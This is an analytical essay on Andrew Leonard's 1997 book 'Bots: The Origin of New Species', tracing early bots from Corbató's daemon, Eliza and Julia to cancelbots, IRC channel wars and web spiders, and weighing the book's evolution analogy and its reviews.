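# Andrew Leonard's "Bots: The Origin of New Species" (1997)

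## The book and what Leonard called a bot

*Bots: The Origin of New Species* is a 1997 book by the American journalist Andrew Leonard about bots, programs that act on a computer network without step-by-step commands from a person. Leonard wrote it for a general audience and modeled it on natural history. He describes the bots of the 1990s internet as having species, habitats and ancestors, and as evolving by fighting.

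Leonard wrote for the technology magazine Wired and covered technology for the online magazine Salon. According to Publishers Weekly, the book grew out of his *Bots Are Hot!* (1996), a feature in Wired's April issue. HardWired, the magazine's book imprint, published the hardcover in 1997. The catalogue record in Open Library's *Bots* (2008) gives the month as July, while Kirkus Reviews gives the date as 15 September. The hardcover had 218 pages, printed in green ink with ragged margins. Penguin published a paperback in September 1998. When the programmers' news site Slashdot reviewed the book the following spring, Leonard agreed in the comments with readers who hated the green ink and recommended the paperback.

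Stern's Slashdot review lists the eight chapters of *Bots*: "A Plague of Barneys", "Daemons and Darwin", "One Big Turing Test", "The Bot Way of Being", "War", "Raising the Stakes", "On the Brink" and "The Technodialectic". The Barneys were bots that looked like a singing purple dinosaur and overran a virtual city. "Technodialectic" is Leonard's word for the cycle in which the fix for one technical problem creates the next.

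The book defines a bot as "a software version of a mechanical robot", as quoted on LibraryThing's *Bots* page. Leonard took the phrase from the article, where he struggled to define a bot. Strictly speaking, he wrote, all bots are autonomous, meaning that they react to their surroundings and make decisions without prompting from their creators. A bot can fetch web pages or explore a game while its owner makes coffee. But for people who cared about bots, "bona fide bots are programs with personality" that talk, joke and have feelings, even if the feelings are only clever algorithms.

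The two tests, autonomy and personality, can give different results. Programs that crawl the web run for hours unattended but have no character apart from the names their programmers gave them. The programs that policed discussion groups failed both tests. Leonard conceded that they lacked "personality, identity, or real autonomy", and their own programmers preferred to call them scripts, but he wrote about them anyway. In practice, a loose kind of autonomy was enough to get a program covered, and personality determined how much attention it received. He never found a firm line between a bot and an "agent", the word companies were then using for software assistants, though "agent" sounded to him like marketing. In his 1999 reply on Slashdot, he called the meaning of "botness" the hardest thing to work out in the book.

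He was on firmer ground describing where bots lived. The article names four habitats:

- **MUDs** are shared text-only worlds in which many users move from room to room and talk; a MOO is a type that users can program. Leonard called them the Africa of bots, the place where online bots first flourished, though by 1996 he thought them a backwater, partly because a bot written for one kind often would not work in another.
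- **Usenet** is a worldwide system of discussion groups whose messages pass from server to server. Its bots either posted messages or, in the case of cancelbots, issued commands to delete other people's.
- **IRC**, or Internet Relay Chat, is live text chat on linked servers, divided into channels. Bots there hosted quizzes, greeted newcomers and fought for control of channels, and Leonard thought they were evolving faster than bots anywhere else.
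- **The web** had spiders, programs that request a page, read its links and request those pages in turn. Despite the name, a spider stays on its owner's machine and sends out requests. Leonard credited the first one to Matthew Gray, an MIT student who wanted to measure the web's growth in the spring of 1993.

### From Socrates to Eliza

The article begins the history of bots in the 1960s, but the book goes back to ancient Athens. Writer Response Theory's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), a blog post that closely follows the book's early pages, traces this lineage. Socrates had a daemon, a spirit he treated as a kind of oracle. Leonard liked the word's moral ambiguity, since a go-between with another world doesn't have to be kind or wicked and can switch from one to the other.

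In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon quick enough to follow single molecules. It minds a door between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools without anyone doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Leonard read the demon as a wish for little helpers who would carry out people's orders in defiance of physics. In 1958, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, a program of many small "demons", each sending its finding to a master demon that makes the decision.

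The first ancestor of bots to run on a computer dates from 1963. Fernando Corbató's team at MIT had built a time-sharing system, which let several people use one IBM 7094 computer at once, and wanted some of its processes to run without constant human supervision. They wrote a program that continually scanned the machine's storage for files that had changed since the last scan. Corbató wanted to name it after Maxwell's demon, and a colleague, Michael Bailey, suggested Socrates' spelling, "daemon". Programmers still use the word for a background program that runs unattended. Leonard calls Corbató's program the "ur-bot", the form from which all later bots descend, though he grants that many programmers would scoff.

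Only a Greek word connects Socrates to Maxwell, and Corbató took only a name from Maxwell. Selfridge gets the credit for bringing "demons" into computer science, but by Leonard's own account Corbató's MIT team was thinking of Maxwell. The analogy is good, because an unseen helper of uncertain loyalty is a fair picture of what bots became, but no engineering connects these stages.

The step from the daemon to Eliza is harder to classify. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza at MIT in the mid-1960s, and its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got the original running again from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives. The original ran on CTSS, MIT's time-sharing system, on an IBM 7094. Eliza and Corbató's daemon therefore shared a campus and a type of machine, but they differed in design, since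 the daemon worked with nobody at the keyboard and Eliza did nothing until somebody typed. Leonard argued that they were related because the daemon influenced generations of MIT graduates who went on to write game bots and chatbots. That influence is difficult to check.

Eliza worked by rules attached to keywords. According to Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, the rules take a sentence apart, test whether its pieces fit a template, and put them back together in a new order. Leonard's article gives an example. He asked Eliza whether it knew that it was the mother of all bots, and it replied, "Does it please you to believe I am the mother of all bots?" The program kept the end of his sentence, changed "you are" to "I am" and added a stock opening, none of which requires information about what a bot or a mother is.

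The article calls Eliza "Bot erectus" and a chatterbot, a bot that converses in text (the word is now usually "chatbot"). The book also calls it the first program "to impersonate a human being successfully". But according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum was building a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and the idea that he had set out to make a chatbot took hold only after the program spread without his help. The word "chatbot" dates from the mid-1990s, about when Leonard started writing about bots.

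After Eliza, the book turns to Parry, which Weizenbaum's colleague Kenneth Colby wrote in 1972 to imitate a person with paranoid schizophrenia, and then to Julia. The links in the family tree are closer to inheritance here, because the programs attempt the same task and Julia uses a recognizably similar method. Leonard called the bot family tree "a confused and contradictory plant" and compared it with a blackberry bush.

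### Julia

Michael Mauldin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote Julia for TinyMUD, a kind of MUD that James Aspnes had created in 1989. Mauldin later told Time magazine that he wanted to use the MUD to stage a Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell whether the other party is human. Leonard's article dates Mauldin's bots to the late 1980s, which is only just right. According to Mauldin's notes, he began work on this family of bots on 25 November 1989, and Julia first went on the network on 8 January 1990.

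Those notes survive in the best account of Julia, a case study in Foner's *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993). Foner, at the MIT Media Laboratory, was fed up with companies that sold file-finders and talking screen accessories as "agents", and he presented Julia as a real one. He called the program "she", against his usual habit, because it so firmly claimed to be female.

Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to a MUD just as a human player would. It conversed by a kind of pattern matching that Foner found "shockingly simple". Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student, asked Julia in a roomful of people whether it was a computer. The program compared her words with a list of patterns in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. Foner prints this part of the code from Colin, a freely available program that shares it with Julia. The code has 24 patterns for questions like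 hers, including `*are*you*robot*`, `*are*you*machine*` and `*are*you*computer*`. If any of them matches, the program picks more or less at random from a small stock of evasive replies. Kozierok's question matched `*are*you*computer*`, and her screen displayed "Julia is offended by Robyn's suggestion."

The method does not analyze grammar, so a player who asked whether Julia was anywhere near the machine shop would also have received an offended reply. When Foner offered Julia cake with glass shards, it accepted with thanks. Foner thought the method worked because Mauldin had patiently collected the things people commonly say and grouped those that deserve the same answer. Julia also had a limited record of the conversation, enough to handle a bare "why?" about its previous remark. When nothing matched, it might claim that the message had scrolled off its screen, or change the subject to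 hockey.

Unlike Eliza, Julia did more than converse. It wandered the MUD, recording each room and the exits that joined it to others, and gave players who asked the way a list of moves to type. Foner, new to a MUD in which Julia had counted 1,605 rooms, relied on it so heavily that he once gave up on a visit because it was offline. Julia always walked instead of teleporting, because walking confirmed that its map was still accurate, and it paused a second or two between moves to limit the load on the server.

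Julia also kept files on people. It scanned the list of connected players every few minutes at most, and had seen at least 2,688 names when Foner asked. A player's file could include a description, an email address, the dates of the first and latest sightings, a remark Julia had overheard and the number of pennies the player had given it (TinyMUDs had a currency). Julia ignored players for days at a time if they had recently attacked it, unless they paid about a hundred pennies. It also used the files for gossip. If someone asked for a quotation from another player, Julia repeated something that player had said in its presence. It took messages for people who were away and delivered them when they logged in, and at one point it held 144 messages for 98 players. Mauldin gave it a song that described all this and included the warning that "Julia's always watching you".

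Some players took a long time to realize that Julia was a program. Foner reprints Mauldin's log of a young man, "Barry", who pursued Julia for 13 days in July 1992 and repeatedly asked how it could type so fast. Foner could not decide whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one. In the part of the study headed *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, a newcomer named Lara also took Julia for a human, but a dull one fixated on hockey, and avoided it after the first couple of encounters. She went back for a longer chat only after Foner had interviewed her, and within about ten minutes the repeated questions showed her that Julia was a program. Foner thought that imitating a human usually made Julia more useful, even to people who knew it was a program, but the imitation plainly put Lara off.

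Julia fared worse with contest judges, who, unlike Barry, had reason to suspect a machine. The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, offered $100,000 for a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test and smaller annual prizes for programs that kept to a single topic. In the first contest Julia's topic was small talk, and when a judge asked its age it replied, truthfully, that it was one year and ten months old. Mauldin then gave it a "contest mode" that switched off some of the helpful answers and added 19 years to its age. Mauldin (1994), in *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test*, covers the program's record in the first three contests, all of which Joseph Weintraub won. In the third, according to Education Week's *Answers* (1994), Mauldin's entry, on pets, came last of three programs.

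It is unclear how much that result should count against Julia, since the judges in the same contest mistook two of the five humans for software. After the competition's first round, Shieber (1993) had already argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful outcome. Mauldin's paper points instead to four years of development as a source of progress, which depended heavily on constant contact with people on TinyMUDs. That contact shaped Julia's code. Foner reports that a large share of the code dealt with detecting and deflecting passes from players, because so many of them were young men.

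In the book, as quoted by Writer Response Theory, Leonard called Julia "a giant step forward for botkind" because it performed services as well as talking and "inspired countless hackers" to build their own bots. The judgment makes sense by his two tests, autonomy and personality. Julia went about its rounds alone and had a personality, whereas Corbató's daemon had autonomy but no personality, and Eliza had a personality of sorts but waited to be spoken to.

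In Julia's case the family tree is literal, because related bots shared much of the same code. Mauldin withheld Julia's code because of the contests, but he told Foner that 85 percent of it was the same as Colin's, which anyone could download. People downloaded Colin, changed a few things and released the results under new names. Leonard's article introduces one of the family, a bot called Newt, as Julia's great-grandson. Newt appeared on DragonMud as a bat-faced homunculus three feet tall, and it gave directions and passed on messages, much as Julia did. Its profile included an apology for its conversation: "I'm not able to string two thoughts together yet."

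## How bots got out of control, and why Leonard called it evolution

Newt caused little trouble, but troublesome bots interested Leonard most. In each of his four habitats, at least one bot got out of control and somebody tried to stop it. These cases led him to theorize that every fix creates a new problem and that bots evolve.

### The Barneys of Point MOOt

Allan Alford, a University of Texas student, ran an experimental virtual city called Point MOOt, where bots at one point made up more than half the population. Some performed city services. Others were prostitutes who propositioned the citizens, or beggars who wouldn't leave until someone gave them money. The Barney bots were men in purple dinosaur suits who wandered around singing "I Love You, You Love Me." Some human players began hunting them, but according to Leonard's article the Barneys spawned faster than the players could kill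 them. Alford, who as "archwizard" had authority over the whole MOO, had to step in.

The article dates this to 1994, while Stern, summarizing the book, puts it in 1993 and blames sloppy programming. I don't know which year is right. The mechanism can be reconstructed from *On-line help* (Kelley, 1994), an essay on whether charities could use MOOs. Every person, place and thing in a MOO is a numbered object with "verbs", pieces of code that govern what it does, and users can write new verbs without leaving the MOO. A bot whose code creates another bot with the same code will keep multiplying until something stops it. Kelley notes that few MOOs gave users unlimited programming and database resources, because the host machines were short of space. A strict enough quota would have limited the number of Barneys without anyone having to hunt them.

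Alford could end the plague because he controlled the whole city. Usenet had no archwizard.

### Cancelling on Usenet

A Usenet cancel message is a request for servers to delete an earlier post. Servers normally ignored a cancel unless it came from the post's author, but anyone could easily forge the author's identity, and cancelbots did so automatically.

One of the earliest was ARMM, short for Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, which Richard Depew of Munroe Falls, Ohio, wrote in the spring of 1993. Depew objected to anonymous posts, many of which came through a server in Finland run by someone called Julf. Leonard writes that Depew designed ARMM only to repost these messages with a warning to readers, not to cancel them. But Depew (1993), in *Re: warning to "sci" anonymous posters*, told people posting anonymously to the science newsgroups that he would run a script to cancel their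 posts unless Julf blocked them. He hadn't read their messages and objected only to the anonymity. He promised to spare any newsgroup whose readers voted to accept anonymous posts, and to run the script for less than 48 hours, to show that enforcement could work.

Depew went ahead. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list reported that ARMM had sent out cancels over a weekend, and Julf (1993), in *Re: Many Important Items in the News*, replied that it had "backfired in a spectacular fashion" by leading many people to defend his service. Leonard may have been describing only the version that Depew ran later, on the night of the accident, but his account of ARMM's purpose is too kind.

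The accident happened on 31 March 1993, or on 30 March according to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang. Depew set the program running in news.admin.policy, the newsgroup where people discussed how to run Usenet. ARMM looked for headers that marked a post as anonymous and posted a response. Its responses also matched its test for anonymity, so it kept responding to them. Each new message added text to the subject line and other headers of the one before, until a single header filled several screens. The flood ran to about 200 messages, crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid line charges to receive Usenet. Some readers knew the word "spam" from MUDs, where it could mean flooding a conversation with text. According to Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, this was the first time anyone applied it to a Usenet posting. Depew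 also used the word when he apologized.

Cancelbots soon gained a better reputation as people used them against deliberate spam. In April 1994 two Phoenix lawyers, Canter and Siegel, hired a programmer to write a script that posted their advertisement for a green card lottery to each of several thousand newsgroups. Rahul Dhesi, a veteran Usenet user, wrote a cancelbot in response. Handler (1995), in *Re: San Francisco Editorial*, credits the Norwegian programmer Arnt Gulbrandsen with the cancelbots that others, including a shadowy figure or group known as Cancelmoose, used against spam. Templeton says people brought Usenet spam under control by applying Depew's principles "with better software engineering skills."

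People could use the same power to suppress speech. In the summer of 1995, someone nicknamed the CancelBunny began cancelling posts in alt.religion.scientology that contained what the Church of Scientology considered its copyrighted material. The book also describes a later, uglier case, mentioned by Kirkus Reviews, in which a bot mass-cancelled messages about minority groups, most prominently Jews and Asians.

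Homer Smith, a former Scientologist, answered the CancelBunny with a bot called Lazarus. It compared a server's log of messages to the Scientology group with the thousands of cancels in a newsgroup called Control, where all cancel commands collected. When it found a match, it posted a notice that someone had cancelled the message. Lazarus didn't restore the message, so the author had to see the notice and repost. Smith told Leonard that a bot that responds automatically to postings can start responding to its own, and then there won't be much of civilization left by morning. ARMM, whose descendants Lazarus was meant to protect people from, had the same bug.

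NoCeM, which Cancelmoose promoted after giving up on cancelbots, left the decision to readers instead of the server. Someone who spots spam issues a cryptographically signed alert. Each reader chooses whose alerts to trust, and the reader's software hides the messages they flag. A bad alert affects only readers who trust its sender, and the message is not deleted. But NoCeM did not end cancelling. Looking back, Templeton describes Usenet as surviving on a combination of cancels, NoCeM messages and server filters.

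### Nickname collisions on IRC

Leonard's article opens with a raid on #riskybus, a channel on EFnet, the main IRC network, where a bot asked quiz questions and kept score. Whoever creates an EFnet channel receives "ops", the power to decide who may join and whom to ban. Gangs, with many teenage boys among their members, competed to take ops from one another.

The raiders, who called themselves Flattie and Int3nSity, exploited the way IRC runs on many linked servers. On the afternoon of 23 October they placed a clonebot, a bot that generates other bots, on a slow server at MIT and waited for a "net split", when a server loses contact with the rest of the network. The split left one human player on their side, and Flattie got rid of him, presumably because they needed the channel to themselves. The clonebot then generated bots with the nicknames of all the players on the other side. IRC does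 not allow two users with the same nickname on a channel, so when the server reconnected, the network threw the real players off, leaving Flattie and Int3nSity in control of #riskybus.

Bot-writers countered this with bots such as Eggdrop, which held a channel while its owner was away and kept a record of who was entitled to ops. The slothbot, an advanced form of Eggdrop, changed its own nickname as soon as it detected a collision knocking someone else off. *The socialization of early Internet bots* (Latzko-Toth, 2017) distinguishes such bots, which sign on to IRC by themselves, from scripts that automate a human user's client, but both could run without constant supervision. Many EFnet operators banned bots and closed the accounts of users who ran them. The bans did little good, because a single server that tolerated bots could expose the whole network, and the operators could not agree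 on a common technical fix.

Some users left and set up their own networks, the best known of which was Undernet. Undernet banned private bots that guarded channels. Instead, users registered new channels with a committee, and a central program called the Xbot protected them. Takeover gangs on EFnet mainly targeted the guarding bots, because a channel's rules were no longer enforced once its bot was gone. Outsiders had not yet found a way to strip the Xbot of its powers, so gangs had much less to gain on Undernet. Undernet's users said the Xbot alone had gone a long way toward making the network peaceful, but Leonard expected somebody to find a way around it.

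### Spiders and the honor system

Web spiders did most of their early damage because they were unsophisticated. A spider's requests are indistinguishable from a person's except that they arrive much faster, and hundreds in a short time could slow a site to a standstill. Some spiders followed links back and forth between the same two pages forever. Others got stuck on pages that generated a new page at every click, or kept requesting a sound or video file that they couldn't process. In November 1995, a robot running from several Norwegian servers worked through the hundreds of pages of Thomas Boutell's World Birthday Web, and the traffic halted his internet provider. The provider recovered only by blocking an entire network of Norwegian addresses.

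Martijn Koster, a Dutch engineer at the British software company Nexor, had suffered from a bad robot early on. By 1994 he was promoting guidelines for programmers to limit how many pages a spider requested per minute and to make it wait before returning to a site. He also devised the robots.txt standard. A spider that follows it first requests a site's robots.txt file, where the administrator lists the addresses that are off limits and can exclude particular spiders by name. The file has no effect on a spider whose programmer didn't make it check, and Koster said that nobody enforced the standard.

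Leonard reports that complaints about robots had plummeted by the end of 1994 but were climbing again by the summer of 1995. Nick Arnett of the software company Verity thought there were simply more robots, because they weren't hard to write, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg expected new clueless beginners every month. Leonard thought the deeper cause was money. Brian Pinkerton had sold his WebCrawler to America Online, Mauldin had left Julia behind to found the Lycos search company, and a large database of web addresses had become valuable. America Online even hired Koster to improve WebCrawler's robot. Programmers on the academic web of 1994 had been protecting a network they all used, but a company might gain by taking what a rival wanted to keep.

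The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it in 1995 was thin. Leonard gives no counts, and his main example comes from Alex Cohen, chief technical officer of The McKinley Group, a web directory in California. Cohen examined his server's logs one week in the spring of 1995 and concluded that another directory company's robot had gone through the site and ignored robots.txt. He suspected an attempt to take his whole catalog, but a careless beginner's robot would have left much the same log, and he couldn't rule out an ordinary spider clicking on everything it found.

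### The technodialectic as an argument

Leonard's cases suggest why he thought fixes would keep causing new problems, though he doesn't set out this technodialectic as a formal argument. Nobody on an open network can stop other people from running new programs, as the EFnet operators found. A fix also often works by giving someone a new power, which other people can then use for their own purposes.

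People on Usenet tolerated forged cancels because they removed spam, but the CancelBunny used them to remove criticism. Handler drafted a proposal to let only a post's author, or the administrator of the server it came from, cancel it. This would have ended censorship by cancelbot, but it would also have stopped Cancelmoose and the other spam cancellers, and he thought they were a good thing.

The other habitats fit less well. robots.txt stopped working well because people with new motives arrived. They would have arrived anyway, so robots.txt did not cause the raids on web directories. Leonard reports no new trouble at Point MOOt that came from Alford's intervention. On IRC, guard bots did provoke better weapons, but the defeat of Undernet's Xbot was still a forecast. The strong version of the technodialectic, in which the fix causes the next problem, therefore describes Usenet and part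 of IRC. The weaker version, that fixes don't last, covers more of the cases, but it is difficult to refute because Leonard sets no time limit. If a fix has worked for years, he can say that its problem hasn't turned up yet.

Leonard also predicted, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that as bots get smarter, the fallout from what they do "will only intensify." This doesn't follow from the cycle, since each new problem could be smaller than the last.

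### Do bots evolve?

In Leonard's account of bot evolution, habitats shape species. All bots, he wrote in the article, consist of the same "DNA", usually C or Perl code, but each has to suit the system it runs on. IRC had channels to seize, so it produced guard bots and clonebots, while the web produced spiders. According to Kirkus Reviews, Leonard also argues in the book that a species can improve only through conflict.

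A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and members with some variations leave more offspring than others. Bots varied. They also had something like inheritance, because anyone could download a bot's source code from an archive and alter it. Mauldin's bots spread in this way, and the slothbot did what Eggdrop did and added a defense. But programmers did this copying, changed the code on purpose, and could borrow good ideas from unrelated bots, which animals can't do. Sometimes only the idea survived. Depew's program was a humiliation, but better programmers adopted its principle.

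Selection is the part of Leonard's evolution analogy that holds up best. He says that each upgrade of IRC's software made whole species of bots extinct, and the analogy works here because a bot that couldn't cope with the new software stopped working, whatever its author wanted. More often, people did the selecting by choosing which code to download and keep. Stern thought that natural selection clearly did not apply to bots, but a reader who commented under the review reasonably asked why a programmer's judgment shouldn't count as natural. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon breeders, and selection by a breeder is still selection. Unlike a breeder, though, a programmer can also design the next generation.

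The self-copying bots in Leonard's cases did not improve, and the ones that improved did so because people rewrote them. The Barneys multiplied without human help, but there is no sign that they differed from one another in ways that affected their chances of surviving or multiplying. The clonebot's copies differed only in their nicknames, which came from the list of players on the channel. In September 1995 someone used a script to post its own code to every newsgroup, but the code still needed a person to run it. This history is closer to that of a technology, such as locks and lockpicks, than to biological evolution.

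The claim about conflict is also too strong. Conflict made IRC bots better at taking and holding channels, which is a narrow improvement. Julia improved because Mauldin had years of conversations to learn from, and web spiders became better behaved in 1994 because their programmers agreed on some rules for them.

### Accident, misuse and escape

Leonard's warnings mix three dangers that call for different remedies. He acknowledged that most of the trouble up to 1996 was accidental. Examples include the Barneys, ARMM, the Norwegian robot, and a vacation auto-responder that began answering its own replies on a mailing list about web robots in December 1995. Better design and testing deal with such bugs, though Leonard expected many more of them as beginners started writing bots.

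Testing doesn't prevent misuse, because a misused bot does what its operator wants, as the clonebot on #riskybus and the CancelBunny did. Leonard expected companies to build bots that stole data or disabled competitors, and he asked how people would respond to white-supremacist bots. A possible forerunner of such bots was "Serdar Argic", an account that filled newsgroups with anti-Armenian propaganda in 1993 and early 1994. Some observers thought it was a program that searched for words like "Turkey", because it once replied to a post whose only relevant words were "turkey casserole". That reply is a good clue, but a person searching for the same word could have made the same mistake.

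Leonard bases the idea that bots might escape their makers largely on what Cohen told him. Cohen said his next web crawler would use a random algorithm to produce mutations, and only the versions that found good information and categorized it accurately would survive. When Leonard asked whether such creatures might break free and run wild on the net, Cohen said, "Sure," reasoning that life had invaded every environment on Earth and would invade this one too.

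Cohen's crawler would have met the conditions for natural selection better than anything else Leonard described, since the variation was to be random and the copying automatic. But it was only a plan, and even if built, the crawler wouldn't necessarily have escaped. It would have had to install itself on someone else's machine, and a mutation that helped it do so would have given it no advantage under a test of accurate cataloging. Programs that could spread this way already existed. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes one released on 2 November 1988, which broke into computers through flaws in versions of the Unix operating system, copied itself to thousands of them and disrupted the internet for many days. It didn't need to mutate to do this, because its author had written it to break in and copy itself.

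David Chess, a researcher at IBM's Watson Research Center, was much less worried. He wrote to Leonard that things like the net "tend to be self-balancing", and that when some behavior does real harm, the community does whatever it takes to get back to an acceptable state. He thought this depended on people working on the dangers. Panic would be in order if nobody were, he said, but people were, and he saw no reason to think they would fall behind. Leonard cites robots.txt as a good example, and the eradication of the 1988 worm is another.

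Chess and Leonard could agree on every case and still disagree about the trend, because Chess focuses on how the Net recovers from a disturbance, while Leonard focuses on the next one. Neither offered a way to measure whether repairs were keeping up with the disturbances. EFnet is the hardest case for Chess, since its operators never agreed on what state would be acceptable, and the users who wanted peace had to build another network. Cohen didn't want a balance at all, and told Leonard, "Ideally, the Net shouldn't be stable," because a good net ought to be prone to breakdown.

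## What reviewers and scholars made of the book

Reviewers in the late 1990s mostly agreed that Leonard wrote well and had talked to the right people. They disagreed about who would want to read the book and, most sharply, about what he counted as a bot.

Kirkus Reviews (1 August 1997) called the book an intriguing and somewhat frightening view of how the fringes of a subculture can affect everyone else. The reviewer thought Leonard's best example of how bots can both help and harm was Usenet. A newsgroup on Russian culture, once cluttered with off-topic and offensive posts, had made a bot its moderator, while elsewhere a bot had mass-cancelled messages about Jews and Asians. The reviewer also enjoyed the jokes, such as the anonymous hacker who denied being a nerd with thick glasses because "I wear contacts."

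The reviewer complained only that the subtitle, *The Origin of New Species*, went a bit far in suggesting that bots could be an artificial form of intelligence. This reading is odd because a new species doesn't have to be intelligent, and Leonard borrowed from Darwin to describe how bots change. Kirkus called his point that species improve only through conflict "well taken", although Julia and the web spiders had both improved by other means.

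Publishers Weekly also liked the Darwinian framing and praised Leonard for raising "fragmented online folklore to a level of history". Its reviewer noted that he told the story in terms of attacks, invasions and "botwars", but thought he never forgot he was writing about code. Some people who had been there gave support to the praise for the history. Stern, who reviewed the book for Slashdot, had used EFnet for almost ten years while avoiding its politics, and learned from Leonard why some users had left to form other networks. A commenter on the review said that parts of the IRC bot wars were "not mentioned anywhere else." Latzko-Toth's academic chapter on IRC bots came out twenty years after the book.

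### A general book about specialist systems

Publishers Weekly thought the book would interest anyone who had ever logged on and used a search engine. Erickson (1999), reviewing it for programmers in the *Programmer's Bookshelf* column of Dr. Dobb's Journal, found it entertaining but couldn't work out whom Leonard had written it for. Erickson thought it had too much technical detail for a general reader and too little for a programmer who wanted to build a bot. The review also said that the book, which had started as a magazine article, read at times like "a far-too-long magazine article". Erickson admired the choice of interviewees, who included the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman, and called the bibliography excellent.

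Stern gave the book 5 out of 10 in April 1999, arguing that Leonard had to define bots very broadly to fill a book. That definition takes in all the background programs on a modern computer, most of which are dull. Leonard therefore concentrated on the visible ones in his four habitats, preferably those that seemed human. The publisher was aiming at a mass market, but most of those readers would never use these systems. Stern advised anyone who wasn't already curious about them to skip the book.

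There is little evidence about who read the book. Stern concluded that *Bots* must be selling well because an online bookseller's software kept it at the top of Stern's personal recommendations for months. But such software matches customers with similar tastes, so a book can top a programmer's list without selling widely. The commenter who valued the IRC chapters thought the audience was small, having found the hardcover marked down twice, to a quarter of its original price. Another commenter ordered the book after reading the first chapter free online, and enjoyed everything except the green ink.

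Stern's other main complaint was that the book's lessons were banal. In Stern's summary, badly tested bots can get stuck in endless conversations with each other, AI bots imitate people badly, and programmers keep rewriting good and evil bots to outwit one another. The first lesson may be obvious, but people hadn't learned it. A vacation auto-responder repeated ARMM's mistake more than two years later. The third lesson describes an arms race but leaves out the more interesting part of Leonard's technodialectic, in which the remedy becomes the next weapon, as cancelbots did.

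Stern's better point was that Leonard could hardly draw trends from bots that had existed for so few years. Leonard could use a few years of IRC and the web to show that fixes fail, but not whether the failures were getting worse.

Despite this, Stern called the book "delightfully cerebral", said its research could not be faulted, and was relieved that Leonard hadn't filled it with friends of Wired posing as experts. Stern most wanted more of chapter 3, on the failure of artificial intelligence, and thought it could have been a book of its own, probably a better one. In that chapter, Leonard describes how early success and bold promises led to a boom in the 1980s, when corporations rushed to buy expert systems, programs meant to hold the accumulated knowledge of hundreds of specialists. Most of these systems needed more people than they replaced. Funding dried up, attendance at the main conferences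 fell, and researchers found that the words "artificial intelligence" were enough to get a grant application rejected.

The score of 5 understates even Stern's opinion of the book. Stern explained in the comments that readers had attacked an earlier review for being too generous to another internet book, Wendy Grossman's *net.wars*, and that Stern may have overcompensated in this one. "It is better than I made it sound", Stern wrote, and told everybody to buy it.

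### The Wumpus

The most heated argument was over whether the monster in Hunt the Wumpus, a text game of the 1970s, is a bot. The player explores a network of caves and tries to shoot the Wumpus from a neighboring room before walking into it. Stern describes the Wumpus as moving at random each time the player moved, and called Chapter 4's treatment of it as a bot "about as ludicrous an argument as you could imagine." Stern also objected to counting Eliza and Corbató's daemon as bots, dismissed the daemon as early backup software, and complained that Leonard's definition would include even the dancing paperclip in Microsoft Word.

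The review takes "bot" to mean any long-lived process that runs with little or no human input. Leonard's own definition was narrower, but he didn't keep to it. Erickson quotes the book as defining a bot as "a supposedly intelligent software program" that is autonomous, has a personality and usually performs a service. The Wumpus fits this definition poorly, since it moved only when the player did and had little personality. Leonard admits that cancelbots don't fit it either.

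*The art of bots* (Plummer-Fernandez, 2018), a doctoral thesis about bots made as art, quotes a passage from Leonard's 1996 article, published the year before the book. In it, he complains that people used the word "bot" "carelessly" for almost any program that did a job on a network, even a spellchecker.

Leonard answered Stern in the comments on 30 April 1999. He accepted the criticism but said in his defense that the book was explicit about how hard bots are to define, particularly in the case of the Wumpus. While researching it, he had written to Eric Raymond, the editor of the Jargon File, to ask if the Wumpus could in any way count as a bot. According to Leonard, Raymond, who later became well known as an open-source advocate, "flamed me so hard for my idiocy I almost had an aneurysm."

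Some of the other commenters were more willing than Leonard to defend the wide definition. One, who signed as Guges and had written bots for a living, said that of course Eliza was a bot, as were the Wumpus and the creatures in the dungeon game NetHack. For Guges, "bot" named a design philosophy, and a program was a bot if its author wanted it to act like an autonomous being, however simple its behavior. This position is coherent and explains why a monster that moves at random could belong with Julia. But it makes the label depend on the author's intention, and the people who wrote cancelbots thought they were writing scripts, so the definition would exclude much of the book's material on Usenet.

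Another commenter thought autonomy was central to the idea but couldn't say what autonomy was. If it means acting only on inputs from the environment and the program's current state, then an ordinary web server has it too. Following the Jargon File, the commenter suggested that a bot differs from other software because it poses as a human, or at least as a character. This definition is close to Leonard's personality test and would exclude the spiders.

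### What later writers used

The New York Times, Holly Gunn, Rod Pollock and Bernard Cohen also reviewed *Bots*. Christy Dena listed these reviews in her 2005 post on Writer Response Theory. By then scholars had begun to use the book as a source.

Brown and Duguid, in *The Social Life of Information* (2000), cite the book twice in a chapter on software agents, and they trust its history more than its forecasts. They quote Leonard's prediction that bots would be ever "more tightly woven into the fabric of our daily lives" beside someone else's estimate of how many computer users would let agents anticipate their needs by 2005. Such predictions, they write, contain a good deal of both reasonable forecasting and "technological evangelism". They object that describing bots in human terms makes human work look simpler than it is. People negotiating often give up a justified demand to stay on good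 terms with the other side. Bots did not do this, and in experiments at IBM and MIT they started severe price wars and drove human suppliers out of the market.

This argument limits what Leonard's personality test can show, though Brown and Duguid don't direct it at him in particular. A program can joke and act offended, as Julia did, without having the judgment that people expect from someone with a personality.

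Brown and Duguid rely on the book for an attack in September 1996, apparently the one Kirkus mentioned, in which a rogue cancelbot deleted 30,000 legitimate messages in one night. In their account, cancelbots began as a well-intentioned remedy for the two lawyers' advertisement but were too tempting to stay in good hands. They describe the technodialectic without using the word, but they leave out Depew, whose cancels came first.

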